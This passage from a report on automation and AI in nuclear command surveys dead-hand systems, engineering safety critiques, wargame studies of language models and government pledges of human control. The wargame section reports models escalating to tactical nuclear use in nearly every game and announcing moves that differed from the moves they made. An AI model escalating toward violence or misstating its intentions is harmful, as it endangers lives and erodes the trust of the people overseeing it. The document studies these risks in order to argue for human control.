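This rule is safer in one way than launching on warning, because it requires explosions. Sunlight on clouds or the rising moon can set off a missile-warning sensor, but neither produces the flash, radiation, shaking and air pressure of a nuclear blast. Yarynich argued that Perimeter could also calm leaders who received an uncertain warning, because they could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died.

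The officers in the bunker were a weak check, however. They would receive their authority only after losing contact with their leaders, so they could not ask anyone whether the system was right. An accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure might have met the first three conditions. Much about Perimeter remains secret, though the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed.

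Schwartz and Horowitz consider a more aggressive use of automation. Suppose that Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any country that helps it. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal because NATO could retaliate, so NATO's leaders might not believe it. If a machine will carry out the threat, Russian leaders can no longer change their minds, and the threat becomes more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this scenario on British members of parliament and the public. Respondents found automated threats more credible, and such threats made them more willing to back down.

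Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous and warn that governments may be tempted to build them. They cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to have its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington.

The survey measured reactions to an imaginary threat, so respondents did not have to wonder whether the machine existed. A real government would have to prove that it did and that leaders could not easily switch it off, since otherwise the machine would add little credibility to the threat. Automation makes the threat more credible by removing human control, which means nobody could stop the machine from launching on a false input.

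### Leveson's engineering objections

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson (2019) argues that designers should keep AI out of nuclear command because nobody can show that it is trustworthy enough. She attributes the absence of a catastrophe mostly to conservative design, which uses simple mechanical safety devices and as little software as possible in critical functions.

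She is mainly concerned with accidents like the one that destroyed Ariane 5, in which components meet their requirements. In one of her examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test followed instructions to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna blocked the dummy, so the software fired a live missile instead.

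In 2005 analysts used a method that Leveson had developed to look for ways in which the US missile-defence system might launch an interceptor by accident. They traced each command through the system and asked when it would be dangerous. She describes three of their findings, using a fictional version of the system:

- Operators could switch off all the options that mark an old radar track as inactive. A mistaken command could then enable firing when there was no threat.
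- When technicians switched a launch station from simulators to live interceptors, there was a short delay before the control computer received the change. A command meant for a test could reach a live interceptor in that time.
- "Fire enable" and "fire disable" travelled on different channels. If the first was delayed, the commands could arrive in the wrong order and leave the station enabled.

At least the first two cases did not require any component to fail. A human operator might not have prevented them, since in the first case the operator's own settings created the danger.

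Leveson's explanation for the good record is hard to test, because luck and human judgement also helped. The warning system relied on computers that produced false alarms in 1979 and 1980, so not every part of the design was simple. Her objection to AI is stronger, because engineers still have no definition of a missile that they could use to verify a network. Leveson also accepts that future command systems will need software in critical functions, and she wants better methods of analysis as well as simpler designs.

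### Language models in wargames

Researchers have also tested how AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published an experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

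In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. This matters because a launch decision must be made within minutes.

The 95 per cent figure does not estimate what an AI would do in a real crisis, because Payne designed the games around nuclear confrontation, offered many nuclear options, and did not have people play the same games for comparison. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five earlier models run eight imaginary countries in a game that offered a wider choice of actions. All five tended to escalate but rarely used nuclear weapons. The difference between the two studies suggests that results depend heavily on the game as well as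 on the model.

Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models directly with teams of national security experts, giving both the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario considerably affected the models' choices. Together, the three studies give good reason not to let such models decide. They are less informative about a model that only summarises intelligence for an officer, which is closer to how armed forces are likely to use one.

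### What governments have promised

In June 2022 Britain said it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. Later that year Britain, France and the United States jointly promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The joint promise covers warnings as well as launch orders, but it does not define which actions are critical or how much a person must do. A crew that approves a computer's classification after a minute, like the crew that shot down the Tornado, might well satisfy that promise.

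In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was important because China had joined it, but it was narrower than the three Western governments' promise. It covered only the decision, and an AI system could produce all the information on which a leader bases that decision. It also provided no way to check whether either country was complying.

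The US Congress then put a similar principle into its defence act for fiscal 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the Lima agreement. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the provision, under which AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decision. That principle does not cover the warning that led to the decision. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Section 1638*, the section's title includes the phrase "sense of Congress", a form that usually expresses an opinion and does not impose a duty.

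In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Three of those six had made the joint promise in 2022.

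Other governments repeated the principle in late 2026. In October, India told the UN that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and supported taking the weapons off alert, News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

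Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result on television the next day, saying that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency was vaguer, saying only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. It is unclear, for example, whether putting missiles on higher alert would count as a major action.

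The United States, China and Russia also pledged at Shenzhen to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, reports no deadline or format for them.

Armed forces are using more AI in the work that comes before a decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One possible model is the rule Strategic Air Command adopted after June 1980, which required duty officers to check a warning against data directly from the sensors.
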